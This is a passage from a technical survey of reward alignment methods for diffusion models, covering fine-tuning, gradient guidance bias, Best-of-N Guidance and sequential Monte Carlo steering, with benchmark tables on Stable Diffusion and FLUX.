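*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si et al., 2026) starts from this variance and proves that, if the samples come from the current model, the gradient of half the variance equals the gradient of the KL from the current model to the target. Both gradients equal the average of −(log w − E[log w]) ∇log q, since subtracting a constant from log w does not change the average. Trajectory balance on the current model's samples therefore makes the same average updates as a policy gradient with a KL penalty, and has the same weakness when the model misses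 half the target. The variance, unlike the KL, depends on where the samples come from, so any advantage in coverage has to come from samples from outside the current model.

*Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) equates the relative trajectory balance loss with Trust-PCL, an older reinforcement learning method that also penalises KL and can learn from other samplers' data. The paper on DAV, discussed below, groups relative trajectory balance with reinforcement learning methods that tend to collapse onto a few modes. That is fair when the model trains on its own samples, but the loss also allows training on samples from other sources.

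Ou and colleagues' method, variance minimisation policy optimisation (VMPO), minimises the variance over single denoising steps instead of whole paths. A separate small network learns the average log weight, because estimating it afresh each time would take many samples. Working step by step requires a reward for each half-denoised image. The whole process targets p* only if that reward matches λ log h_t, which VMPO has to approximate. One version, VMPO-R2G, uses the return-to-go (the reward still to come), and the other, VMPO-Diff, uses differences in reward between steps.

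They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPS v2 and generated ten images for each of 100 test prompts.

| Method | HPS v2 | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.237 | 0.272 | 0.033 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.265 | 0.345 | 0.322 |
| VMPO-R2G | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.343 | 0.367 |
| VMPO-Diff | 0.282 | 0.262 | 0.497 | 0.292 |

VMPO-R2G achieves slightly higher reward than GRPO and noticeably more diversity. VMPO-Diff has the highest reward but the lowest diversity, a third below the base model's. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that both VMPO and GRPO are open to reward hacking. VMPO generates its training paths from the current model, so there is no theoretical reason to expect better coverage than GRPO's. The differences between the VMPO versions probably come more from how they assign reward to partial images.

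### Searching and then absorbing the results

If outside samples are the way to avoid collapse, a natural source is a search that finds good outputs more reliably than the current model does. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced DAV, which alternates between searching and updating the model. The search takes a lot of compute but happens only during training.

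The search step generates images from the current model. At each denoising step, it draws several candidates for the next partial image, nudged along the reward's gradient if there is one, and picks among them with weights that favour high predicted reward. Particle samplers do much the same at inference, but to produce final samples rather than training data. The training step then fits the model to the paths found by the search, using ordinary maximum likelihood. This minimises KL(search||model), the direction of the KL divergence that penalises missing modes.

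The DAV experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 40 animal prompts, with a learned aesthetic score as the reward. LPIPS measures the visual difference between images, and ImageReward estimates whether people would still like the results. DAS searches at inference time with the unmodified base model, while "DAV with search" runs the search step once more on the trained model. DAV-KL adds a penalty for diverging from the base model.

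| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity (LPIPS) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV with search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV-KL with search | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

DAV beats the other fine-tuning methods on all three measures, even though the table shows DDPO and DRaFT at their last checkpoints before over-optimisation. DAS, which searches with the original model, achieves a higher reward than DAV-KL with no measurable loss of diversity, so DAV-KL's advantage over DAS is faster inference. Plain DAV achieves a higher reward than DAS but loses some diversity.

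Lee and colleagues also applied DAV to a model of DNA enhancers, sequences that increase gene activity. They trained two activity predictors on separate halves of the data, using one as the reward and the other for evaluation. This makes it harder for a model to score well by exploiting the reward predictor's mistakes. DAV had the best balance of predicted activity and diversity among the methods compared.

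Each step introduces its own error. The search needs the look-ahead function, which DAV estimates by predicting the finished image from the partial one and scoring the prediction. This estimate ignores the range of possible finished images, and the predictions are poor when the image is mostly noise. DAV also discounts the reward at early denoising steps, almost to nothing at the start, which makes training more stable but keeps the early choices close to the base model's. In the two-token version of the three-output model, a search with no influence on the first token would keep the chance of A at 0.7 however many rounds it ran, and the model would end up at (0.7, 0, 0.3). Since early denoising steps determine the kind of image, the discount may well account for some of DAV's diversity.

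Training can't recover a mode that the search missed, even if the model covers every mode in the search results. A finite network trained for a few updates also won't reproduce those results exactly. DAV's reward is 9.18 with search and 8.04 without it, but this gap does not measure the training error, because the extra search tilts the trained model again and would raise the reward even if training had reproduced the previous results perfectly.

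A larger problem is that each search tilts the current model, not the original base, so the effective λ keeps shrinking, as it can under a penalty for distance from a recent copy. If the three-output model had already reached p* at λ = 1, another exact round with no discount would take it to the tilt at λ = 0.5, which gives output 3 a probability of 0.715 instead of 0.373. Without the extra penalty, DAV therefore does not settle at p*, and the number of rounds determines how far it goes. Its high reward seems to depend on repeatedly tilting the current model, since the aesthetic score failed to rise when Lee and colleagues always searched for samples from the tilt of the original model. DAV-KL's penalty limits this drift, but the point where the penalty balances the search is generally not p* either.

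Denker and colleagues use a similar loop with a fixed target. They generate paths from the current model, keep each one with a probability based on its importance weight, and train the model on the outputs of the paths they keep. The weight includes the ratio p(path)/q(path), which corrects for any tilting the model has already learned. Once the model samples p*, all the weights are equal and further training leaves it unchanged. Denker and colleagues prove that every exact round improves the penalised objective. The method does not need to pass gradients back through the sampling process.

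This approach is weakest when the current model is far from p*, because a few paths then have nearly all the importance weight and the program rejects most of what it generates. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoided importance weights in Adjoint Matching because the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the dimension of the process. Denker and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with their method, but for models of that size they discuss additional regularisation and approximations, which the proof for exact rounds does not cover.

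## Gradient guidance with an estimated look-ahead

A designer who fine-tunes a model has to train it again for every new reward. Gradient guidance leaves the weights alone and changes only the sampling: at each step, the sampler adds a push towards higher reward to the base model's motion. With the memoryless schedule, the exact rule is

dx/dt = v(x, t) + ((1 − t)/t) ∇log h_t(x)

where v is the base velocity. The outputs then follow p*. Since nobody can compute h_t for an image model, practical samplers estimate it from one or a few completions, meaning finished outputs that the base could reach from x. The choice of estimate largely determines which distribution they sample from instead of p*.

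### Two estimates of the look-ahead

The cheaper estimate uses Tweedie's formula, which gives the average completion from a single pass of the network. For the linear path it is

m(x, t) = E[x_1, given x_t = x] = x/t + ((1 − t)²/t) s(x, t)

where s is the score. The sampler evaluates the reward on this one predicted output and sets h_t(x) ≈ exp(r(m)/λ). The guidance is then Jᵀ∇r(m)/λ, where J is the derivative of m with respect to x.

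Computing J requires backpropagating through the network, so some methods leave it out. *TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the reward's gradient directly to the predicted image and continues sampling from there. Its reward is computed from the generator and measures how much better the whole prompt explains an image than each of its concepts does alone. This is meant to keep the generator from omitting a concept, such as the moon in "astronaut on moon". On the GenEval prompts, correcting the first five of 50 steps raised a text-image alignment score from 0.393 to 0.519. CFG++, a sampling rule that uses no reward, scored nearly as high, at 0.507.

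The average completion, m, may not look like any possible output. If a noisy image could still become a zebra facing left or one facing right, m is a blur of both, and the reward model scores this blur even though it was trained on clean pictures.

The other common choice, the plug-in estimate, draws k separate completions z_1, …, z_k and averages over them:

ĥ = (1/k) Σ exp(r(z_i)/λ).

If each z_i is a differentiable function of x and some random noise, the guidance is

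∇log ĥ = Σ w_i ∇r(z_i)/λ, with w_i = exp(r(z_i)/λ) / Σ_j exp(r(z_j)/λ),

where the gradients are with respect to x. Each completion takes many network passes, unless a separately trained network can jump to it in one, so k is usually small.

On average ĥ equals h_t, but the logarithm of ĥ does not average to log h_t. The error is easiest to see with k = 1. The only weight is then 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and for a smooth reward the average guidance is

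∇E[r(x_1), given x_t = x]/λ.

One-sample guidance therefore follows the average reward of the completions, whereas exact guidance follows the logarithm of the average exponential.

### The bias for a Gaussian base

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated what this substitution does to the finished outputs. They let the sampler's steps become very small, so that the randomness of individual completions averages out and only the bias remains. Suppose the base is Gaussian with variance s, the reward is −(x − a)² for some target point a, and u = s/λ. The exact tilt moves the mean a fraction 2u/(1 + 2u) of the way to a and leaves a variance of s/(1 + 2u). One-sample guidance moves the mean by the fraction

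√(πu) exp(−u) erfi(√u)

and leaves a variance of s exp(−2u). Here erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function that grows very fast.

| u = s/λ | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample | Variance, exact | Variance, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67s | 0.61s |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33s | 0.14s |
| 2.25 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.18s | 0.011s |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.11s | 0.0003s |

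Above about u = 0.85, one-sample guidance moves the mean past the point where the reward is highest. As u grows, the variance under guidance shrinks exponentially, while the variance of the exact tilt shrinks only like 1/(1 + 2u).

The cause is visible in the two guidance terms. If v_t is the variance of the completions from x, and m their mean, then

exact: (2J/λ)(a − m)/(1 + 2v_t/λ)

one sample: (2J/λ)(a − m).

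Only a gentle push is needed while the completions still vary widely, because some of them will land near the point a anyway and the tilt can favour those later. One-sample guidance instead applies the full push at every step. Scoring Tweedie's prediction gives exactly the same term in this Gaussian case, because the average reward differs from r(m) only by v_t, which does not depend on x.

One-sample guidance is worse than an exact tilt with too small a λ, because it lies further from the base at the same average reward. With s = λ = 1, a base mean of 0 and a = 2, the exact tilt has an average reward of −0.78 and lies 1.10 nats from the base. One-sample guidance has an average reward of −0.16 and lies 2.88 nats from the base, and its objective is 1.16 below the best possible. An exact tilt with λ of about 0.25 would also have an average reward of −0.16, but would lie 2.24 nats from the base,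 which is 0.64 nats less than one-sample guidance.

More samples correct this slowly. With k completions, the weights w_i are largest for those nearest to a, but the most extreme of k Gaussian draws lies only about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that going from one sample to k can move the final outputs by at most a constant times √(log k). Their bounds also give a minimum k for removing the bias at any one step. When v_t = λ = 1, this takes at least eight samples if the average completion is three standard deviations from a, and about 3,000 if it is six. An image has many thousands of dimensions, and the distance from m to a tends to grow with the number of dimensions, but the √(log k) bound does not.

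### Damping the push

Since the exact term differs from the one-sample term only by the factor 1 + 2v_t/λ, dividing by that factor removes the bias. This is the same as replacing λ with

λ_t = λ + 2v_t, where v_t = s(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²s).

With s = λ = 1, the KL weight falls from 3 at the start to 2 half-way and 1 at the end. This reward damping requires no extra computation, and it is exact for a Gaussian base with the same variance in every direction. For other base distributions, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat s as a setting to tune.

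It does not correct every kind of guidance. Flow map reward guidance uses the single completion that the base model reaches without added noise. With s = λ = 1, it moves the mean 0.96 of the way to a without overshooting, but leaves a variance of only 0.002s. No choice of λ_t corrects this guidance, because its two error terms require different factors.

Practical samplers also start with less noise than the memoryless schedule requires, which makes the shift too small and the variance too large. This error has the opposite sign to the overshoot and offsets part of it, but no practical schedule makes the two cancel exactly.

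### Choosing between modes

Pulling outputs too hard towards a nearby target is one failure. Guidance can also leave outputs in the wrong mode altogether. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's example, the base is an equal mixture of two narrow, well-separated Gaussians, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 on the right and −R on the left. The tilt gives the right-hand mode a probability of

1/(1 + exp(−R/λ)).

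Plug-in guidance gives it 1/2 for every finite k. The reward is flat on both sides of zero, so every completion has a reward gradient of zero and the guidance term is always zero.

They recommend running the guided sampler n times and keeping the best output, which picks the right-hand mode with probability 1 − 2^(−n). This does select modes, but n has to suit the target. At R/λ = 1, the tilt gives the right-hand mode a probability of 0.73. Best-of-4 gives it 0.94, with an approximation error of 0.142 nats, slightly more than the 0.120 nats of guidance without selection. Best-of-2 gives 0.75, which is almost right. Their experiment used R/λ = 5, where the tilt gives 0.993 and best-of-8 gives 0.996, so the overshoot is small. With several modes of different rewards, no single n would generally match the tilt, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

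The exact figure of 1/2 depends on the reward being a step. With a smooth bump centred in the right-hand half instead, plug-in guidance did favour that side. But guidance can still be inaccurate when the reward is smooth. In one experiment, a model was trained on points spread evenly over 18 squares of a checkerboard, and the reward was for closeness to one spot. The total variance of the outputs was 0.457 under the exact tilt, 1.930 with one-sample guidance and 1.397 with eight samples. Guidance gave higher variance because many outputs stayed in distant squares. One-sample guidance left about four times the exact variance here, although it leaves too little within a single Gaussian.

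### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi then guided FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion weights. When the reward was blueness, ordinary guidance turned a painter's portrait into a flat blue image with no painter. When the reward was brightness inside a circle, it removed the welder standing there. With ImageReward, the output lacked the requested split between a miner's work and his family dinner. The damped runs raised the reward while keeping the painter, the welder and the split scene.

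These examples have four images per setting and do not isolate the effect of guidance timing. Most of the damped runs used λ = 0.01 and s = 0.01, which keeps λ_t close to 0.03 for the first half of generation. Guidance acted on only five of the 28 steps, apparently all early, so damping divided its strength by about three throughout. Weaker guidance may therefore explain much of the improvement.

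In one test with numerical results, the prompt was for a diner with a neon sign, and the reward was a vision-language model's confidence that the image clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives the model's average probability of answering yes over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
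| Guided, one sample | 0.626 | 0.761 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guided, eight samples | 0.776 | 0.851 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guided, damped | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. This is better described as failure than as hacking a complex reward, which is what Dandapanthula and Boffi call it, because reward over-optimisation would have raised the measured score. Damped guidance did better, though its lead over the unguided model for single images (0.826 against 0.781) is within the reported uncertainty. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds to generate, and a one-sample guided image took 11 to 23. Generating two unguided images took only a little longer than generating one damped image, and the better of the two scored 0.857. For this reward, using compute for selection was at least as useful as using it for guidance.

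### Too little reward, or too much

The term "guidance" covers estimators whose errors go in opposite directions, so published claims about it that seem to contradict each other can both be right. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, say that approximate guidance fails to optimise the reward effectively and that over-optimisation is the problem with fine-tuning. Dandapanthula and Boffi say that guidance over-optimises.

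A third estimator explains much of the "too little" side. It avoids differentiating the reward by using the same identity as a policy gradient:

∇E[f(z)] = E[f(z) ∇log p(z | x)]

where p(z | x) is the base's probability of finishing at z from x. Reinforcement learning calls this REINFORCE. Applied to the look-ahead function, it gives the guidance Σ w_i ∇log p(z_i | x), with the same weights as before. When k = 1 the weight is again 1, but this time the reward drops out completely and the average push is zero. With more completions, the push still cannot exceed the largest of the k terms, however steep the reward is.

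For example, suppose the completions are Gaussian with variance 1, the reward is r(x) = x and λ = 0.2. The exact guidance is then 5J. REINFORCE with four completions gives at most 1.03J on average, while the plug-in estimate is exact for any number of completions because they all have the same reward gradient. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this contrast on a similar Gaussian problem.

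They propose applying REINFORCE to the plain average reward instead of estimating h_t. The push is then ∇E[r(x_1), given x_t = x]/λ, which contains no logarithm, and its estimate is unbiased for any number of exact completions. They compared this method with DOIT, which applies REINFORCE to h_t, and with SVDD, which draws several candidates at each step and selects among them. The table gives ImageReward for 32 images of a golden-yellow lion.

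| Generator | Unguided | DOIT | SVDD | Steepest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | −0.39 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.66 |

For smooth rewards, steepest guidance has the same average push as one-sample plug-in guidance. Takakura and colleagues use it in a noisy sampler, so the final distributions may not match Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas. Takakura and colleagues present this guidance direction as an improvement, while Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse the same direction as the source of reward hacking. Takakura and colleagues' table reports only reward, with the strength tuned separately for each method, whereas Dandapanthula and Boffi compare with the exact tilt.

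Takakura and colleagues' own test, with modes at −3 and 3 and a reward of 10 for positive outputs, supports both views. Sampled guidance based on h_t sometimes led to the wrong mode. Steepest guidance led to the right one, which the plug-in estimate could not have done with a step reward, but the resulting distribution had the wrong shape. A regularised version, which adds noise and an extra pull towards the base's density, came close to the exact tilt. On images, it also gave a better trade-off between blueness and ImageReward, which they used as a proxy for fidelity.

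How well guidance works depends as much on the reward as on the estimator. One-sample plug-in guidance has no bias for a linear reward on a Gaussian base, overshoots when the reward has a peak that samples can reach, and does nothing when the reward is flat within each mode. If most of the available reward lies in another mode, guidance can easily leave the average reward too low while also narrowing the current mode. A chart of average reward would then suggest under-optimisation, even though the images would look over-optimised.

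Learned rewards add a weakness that a better estimate of h_t would not remove. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) argues that pixels and latent codes have so many unstructured dimensions that a sampler can achieve a high reward with meaningless noise. It proposes optimising a text embedding instead.

### Best-of-N Guidance

Another way to avoid the reward's gradient is to steer partial outputs towards one another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, denoise N images in parallel. At each guided step, the method works as follows:

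1. Compute Tweedie's prediction m_i for every image in progress.
2. Score the predictions and call the highest-scoring one m_best.
3. Add (m_best − m_i)/σ_t² to the score of each image, where σ_t is the current noise level.

At full strength, the third step makes every image's predicted output equal to m_best. The best image gets no push. Ordinary sampling already computes these predictions, so the only extra work is scoring them.

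Kim and colleagues prove that this is the limit, as λ approaches 0, of an estimator that averages the predictions with weights that increase with reward. Best-of-N Guidance therefore does not target a particular tilted distribution. Users control its strength with a multiplier and the range of steps in which it acts, and they have to search for that range again for each new generator. The range matters because early predictions are too blurred to score accurately, and late ones come after the main features are settled.

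Kim and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N and with sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial images and drops others. The method ranked first in 29 of 36 comparisons. These covered two generators with two samplers each, two to four images per prompt, and three scores, one of which was ImageReward, the reward used for guidance. With four images and a 50-step sampler on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the best image's ImageReward was 0.793, against 0.682 for best-of-N. On the larger SDXL, the gap was smaller, at 1.149 against 1.140. Most of the seven comparisons where the method did not rank first were on SDXL's GenEval scores.

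They also averaged over all four images for each prompt instead of keeping the best, which allows a comparison with other guidance methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Universal guidance follows the reward's gradient through Tweedie's prediction. DATE adjusts the text embedding during sampling, and LiDAR steers with a set of finished samples it generates in advance.

| Method | ImageReward | CLIP score | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
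|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 7.07 |
| Best four of five | 0.180 | 0.275 | 0.453 | 8.83 |
| Universal guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 | 58.36 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.438 | 32.89 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.478 | 13.41 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 8.06 |

Universal guidance clearly over-optimised. It raised the reward used for guidance, but the other two scores fell below those of the unguided model, and it took eight times as long. Best-of-N Guidance raised all three scores and took 14% more time.

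Every score in the table is computed on one image at a time, so none would show whether the four images had become alike, an obvious risk when all of them are pulled towards the same prediction. Kim and colleagues report more diversity than sequential Monte Carlo at equal reward, but sequential Monte Carlo loses diversity whenever it copies an image. With HPS v2 as the guiding reward, the average GenEval score rose from 0.427 to 0.487, but the best image scored 0.514, compared with 0.517 for ordinary best-of-N, so the guidance helped there mainly when users wanted several good images rather than one.

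## Sequential Monte Carlo steering

Gradient guidance steers each output separately, so an error in the estimated look-ahead function directly affects the result. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the same kind of estimate but generates K partial outputs, called particles, together. During generation, it copies promising particles and drops others, using weights that also correct for errors in the estimate. With enough particles, the outputs follow p* even if the estimate is poor.

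### Propose, weight, resample

The sampler draws K starting points from the base model's noise and gives each one the weight ĥ(x), where ĥ is the estimated look-ahead function. Each step then has three parts:

1. Propose: move each particle from x to a new state x′ drawn from a proposal π(x′|x). This can be the base model's own step p(x′|x), or that step with a push towards higher reward.
2. Weight: multiply the particle's weight by [ĥ(x′)/ĥ(x)] × [p(x′|x)/π(x′|x)]. The first factor is the change in estimated future reward, and the second corrects for any difference between the proposal and the base.
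3. Resample: draw K particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and make all the weights equal again.

At the end, ĥ is exactly exp(r/λ). Over a whole path, the intermediate values of ĥ cancel, and the second factor turns the proposal's path probability into the base's. A path's probability under the proposal times its total weight is therefore p(path) exp(r/λ), the unnormalised tilt. This holds for any positive intermediate values of ĥ, so bias in an estimated look-ahead only makes the weights more uneven.

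The exact tilt also divides by Z, an average over all paths. SMC divides by the total weight of K particles, a noisy estimate of the same average that becomes less noisy as K grows. Kim and colleagues prove that in DAS, their SMC sampler for diffusion models, averages over the weighted particles converge to averages under p*, with errors that shrink like 1/√K. Their proof assumes that partial outputs are bounded. Gaussian noise breaks this assumption, but cutting off its extreme tails would make no practical difference.

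With a fixed number of particles K, the sampler's output distribution has an error. With one particle, dividing by the total weight cancels the reward, so the sampler follows its proposal. In the two-token model at λ = 1, a sampler with two particles, base proposals and the exact look-ahead function gives (0.573, 0.240, 0.187) if it returns one final particle with probability proportional to its weight. This is less than half-way from the base's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to the target's (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). The shortfall is 0.117, compared with 0.138 for soft best-of-2, which is the same algorithm with a single resampling at the end.

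### Four particles at one resampling step

The effective number of particles measures how uneven the weights are. If W_k is particle k's share of the total weight, it equals

1 / Σ W_k².

This is K when all shares are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Suppose four particles have equal weights before the reward is applied, and their estimated rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last two columns apply when the sampler makes four independent draws.

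| λ | Shares of the weight | Effective number | Average number of different survivors | Chance that all four are copies of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.12, 0.86 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 93% |

At λ = 0.25, nearly every surviving particle is a copy of the same one. Copies diverge only through the noise in the remaining steps, so copies made early can still become different pictures, while those made late differ only in detail.

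To limit copying, many samplers resample only when the effective number falls below a threshold such as K/2. Here that rule would trigger resampling at the two smaller values of λ but not at λ = 1. It cannot make the outputs of one run independent, because they may still share ancestors even when K is large enough for any single output to follow p* closely.

### Proposals that look ahead

The base model's step is an inefficient proposal if the base rarely moves towards high reward. Twisted SMC instead forms its proposal by multiplying the base probability of each next state by a look-ahead estimate ψ and rescaling. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that if ψ is the exact look-ahead function, every path has the same weight and the proposal already samples p*, so one particle is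 enough.

Language models suit this method because they have a finite list of next tokens, so the rescaling is a sum over that list. If the twisted sampler in the two-token model uses the earlier mistaken look-ahead value of 3.79 after B, it proposes B with probability 0.619 instead of 0.647. It also gives paths through B a weight of 2.07 and paths through A a weight of 1.84, which restores the right proportions as K grows. A hundred particles from this sampler end with an effective number of about 99.7, compared with 51 for a hundred that follow the base model and never resample. For a real vocabulary, computing ψ for every possible next token usually requires a trained network.

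Two earlier methods brought these ideas to diffusion models. The twisted diffusion sampler (2023) was designed for conditional sampling, such as generating images of a given class, and approaches the exact distribution as the number of particles grows. Feynman–Kac (FK) steering (2025), named after a formula for averages of weights multiplied along random paths, extended SMC to general rewards, including those without a gradient, because it can use the base model's steps as proposals. Wang and colleagues point out that with these proposals the reward acts only after the particles have moved, so many may already be in low-reward regions when selection begins.

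### DAS

Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) combines SMC with gradient guidance. Kim and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in fine-tuning to minimising KL(q||p*), which penalises q little for missing modes of p*. They attribute under-optimisation in guidance to poor early predictions of the finished image. DAS therefore uses guidance only to propose samples, then weights them to correct for errors in the guidance.

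Its look-ahead estimate is

ĥ(x) = exp(b r(m)/λ)

where m is Tweedie's prediction of the finished image and b rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The proposal adds σ²(b/λ)∇r(m) to the mean of the base step, where σ² is the variance of that step's noise. Raising b gradually is called tempering. After s steps,

b = (1 + γ)^s − 1

until b reaches 1. With γ = 0.008, b is 0.08 after ten steps, 0.49 after 50 and 1 after about 90. The blurred early predictions therefore have little say in which particles survive, and the limit is still p* because b ends at 1.

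Kim and colleagues prove that tempering never raises their upper bound on the sampling error. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, but tempering also did better in their tests. When the reward was an aesthetic score, SMC with tempering needed only four or eight particles to score high on both that reward and ImageReward, which was not optimised. Without tempering, SMC scored poorly on ImageReward even with 32 particles.

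The first test of DAS used points in a plane. The base was a mixture of Gaussians, and one of the two rewards was −x²/100 − y², which favours a horizontal band containing several modes. Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation missed modes, while guidance left the average reward low. DAS covered all the modes and had the smallest earth mover's distance from the target, which is the least average distance points must move to turn one set into the other. A model trained from scratch with the target's gradient built into its network also found every mode, though it was less accurate than DAS. Fine-tuning a pretrained model with the same network design missed some.

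The main comparison used Stable Diffusion v1.5, with 16 particles and 100 steps. In separate experiments, the reward was the aesthetic score (with λ = 0.01) or PickScore, a learned model of human preference (with λ = 0.0001). The fine-tuning baselines included DDPO and AlignProp, with and without a KL penalty, and three methods represented guidance. All were tested on prompts that the fine-tuned models had not seen in training. Kim and colleagues' plots show three groups:

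- DDPO and AlignProp reached high target rewards but had low diversity and did worse on HPS v2 and ImageReward, the two preference scores held out as checks. AlignProp's KL penalty did not prevent this.
- The guidance methods kept their diversity but gained little reward.
- DAS matched or exceeded the fine-tuned models' target rewards, with diversity and held-out scores like those of the guidance methods or better.

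The DAV experiments described earlier also put DAS ahead of DDPO on both aesthetic score and diversity.

The next table gives the PickScore results for two base models. CLIP entropy measures how widely the images spread in the feature space of CLIP, an image-text model. DPO-SDXL is a version of SDXL fine-tuned on preference pairs. DAS used only four particles on SDXL.

| Model | PickScore (target) | HPS v2 | ImageReward | CLIP entropy | Diversity (LPIPS) |
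|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 46.0 | 0.662 |
| With DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 46.0 | 0.647 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 46.1 | 0.568 |
| DPO-SDXL | 0.23 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 46.7 | 0.61 |
| With DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 46.1 | 0.608 |

Diversity barely changes on the older model, but the distribution may still have moved far from the base. The gain in PickScore is 0.036, or 360 times λ. If DAS sampled p* exactly, KL(p*||p) and KL(p||p*) would add up to 360 nats, by the earlier identity for the size of the gain. So either the outputs are very far from the base by this measure or they do not follow p*, and we cannot determine which from the scores.

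DAS is most convenient when the reward keeps changing, because it needs no training. Kim and colleagues combined the aesthetic score with CLIPScore at seven weightings and got better trade-offs than by interpolating between fine-tuned models. For a prompt that asked for classic cars, people and a dog, DAS included the dog whenever the aesthetic score's weight was below 0.9, while the fine-tuned models sometimes left it out.

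DAS was also tested with a limited number of reward evaluations. It used four particles and sampled with a learned substitute for the reward, which was updated as new scores came in. After 1,024 evaluations, one version of DAS had an aesthetic score of 6.77, close to the 6.88 of SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator after each update. That version had a higher ImageReward than SEIKO (1.25 against −0.31) and higher diversity (0.66 against 0.51). The same approach handles rewards without a gradient. When the aim was a small JPEG file, the average size fell from 116 kilobytes to 71 with DAS, compared with 84 for DDPO.

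All this increases the computation needed for each image. Sixteen particles over 100 steps require 1,600 particle steps instead of 100, and each also needs the reward's gradient through the network. With the four particles that Kim and colleagues recommend for quick experiments, the total is 400. They report compute in floating-point operations instead of seconds. At equal compute, with between 1 and 128 particles, DAS scored higher on PickScore and HPS v2 than best-of-N or SMC without guidance and tempering.

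### Choosing the starting noise

DAS starts its particles from Gaussian noise. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ψ-Sampler* that the reward should influence the choice of starting noise. The push in the proposal is proportional to the variance of the step's noise, which falls to zero, so late steps can hardly move a particle. Crossing from one mode to another also gets harder as the distribution sharpens.

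They draw the starting noise from a Gaussian tilted by exp(r(m)/λ), where m is the output predicted from that noise. The later weights divide by the same factor, so the limit does not change. Sampling this tilt is difficult, because the noise for the image generator FLUX has 65,536 dimensions. Standard Langevin samplers, which follow the gradient with added randomness and then accept or reject each move, reject almost every move at that size unless their steps are tiny. Ψ-Sampler uses a proposal that can be written as

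x′ = a x + √(1 − a²) (z + (√ε/2) ∇r(m)/λ), with a = (1 − ε/4)/(1 + ε/4),

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ε is the step size. Without the reward term, x′ has the same Gaussian distribution as x in any number of dimensions, and the sampler would accept every move. Rejections therefore come only from the reward.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on placing objects in given boxes, drawing a given number of objects and raising an aesthetic score. It achieved the highest target reward on all three tasks, ahead of SMC from ordinary noise and SMC from the best K of N random starts. The benefit depends on how well the starting noise predicts the output. Yoon and colleagues note that recent distilled models have nearly straight paths, which make early predictions clearer. Under a memoryless schedule, the output is independent of the starting noise, so there would be no gain.

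### Learning the proposal in rounds

Wang and colleagues' method, TRI-TSMC, improves the proposal while sampling. It runs twisted SMC with the current ψ, computes the weight of each finished path, and fits a new ψ that makes the heavily weighted paths more likely. To stop a few paths from dominating the fit, it first raises every weight to a power τ between 0 and 1. In the four-particle example, τ = 0.25 turns the weights for λ = 0.25 into those for λ = 1, which doubles the effective number of particles from 1.04 to 2.09. TRI-TSMC picks τ so that the new target lies in a trust region, the set of distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the current proposal.

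The method was compared with FK steering and best-of-N on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using ImageReward as the reward. The ImageReward and HPS scores are for the best image in each set.

| Method | Paths | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.246 |
| FK steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.261 |
| Best-of-N | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| FK steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
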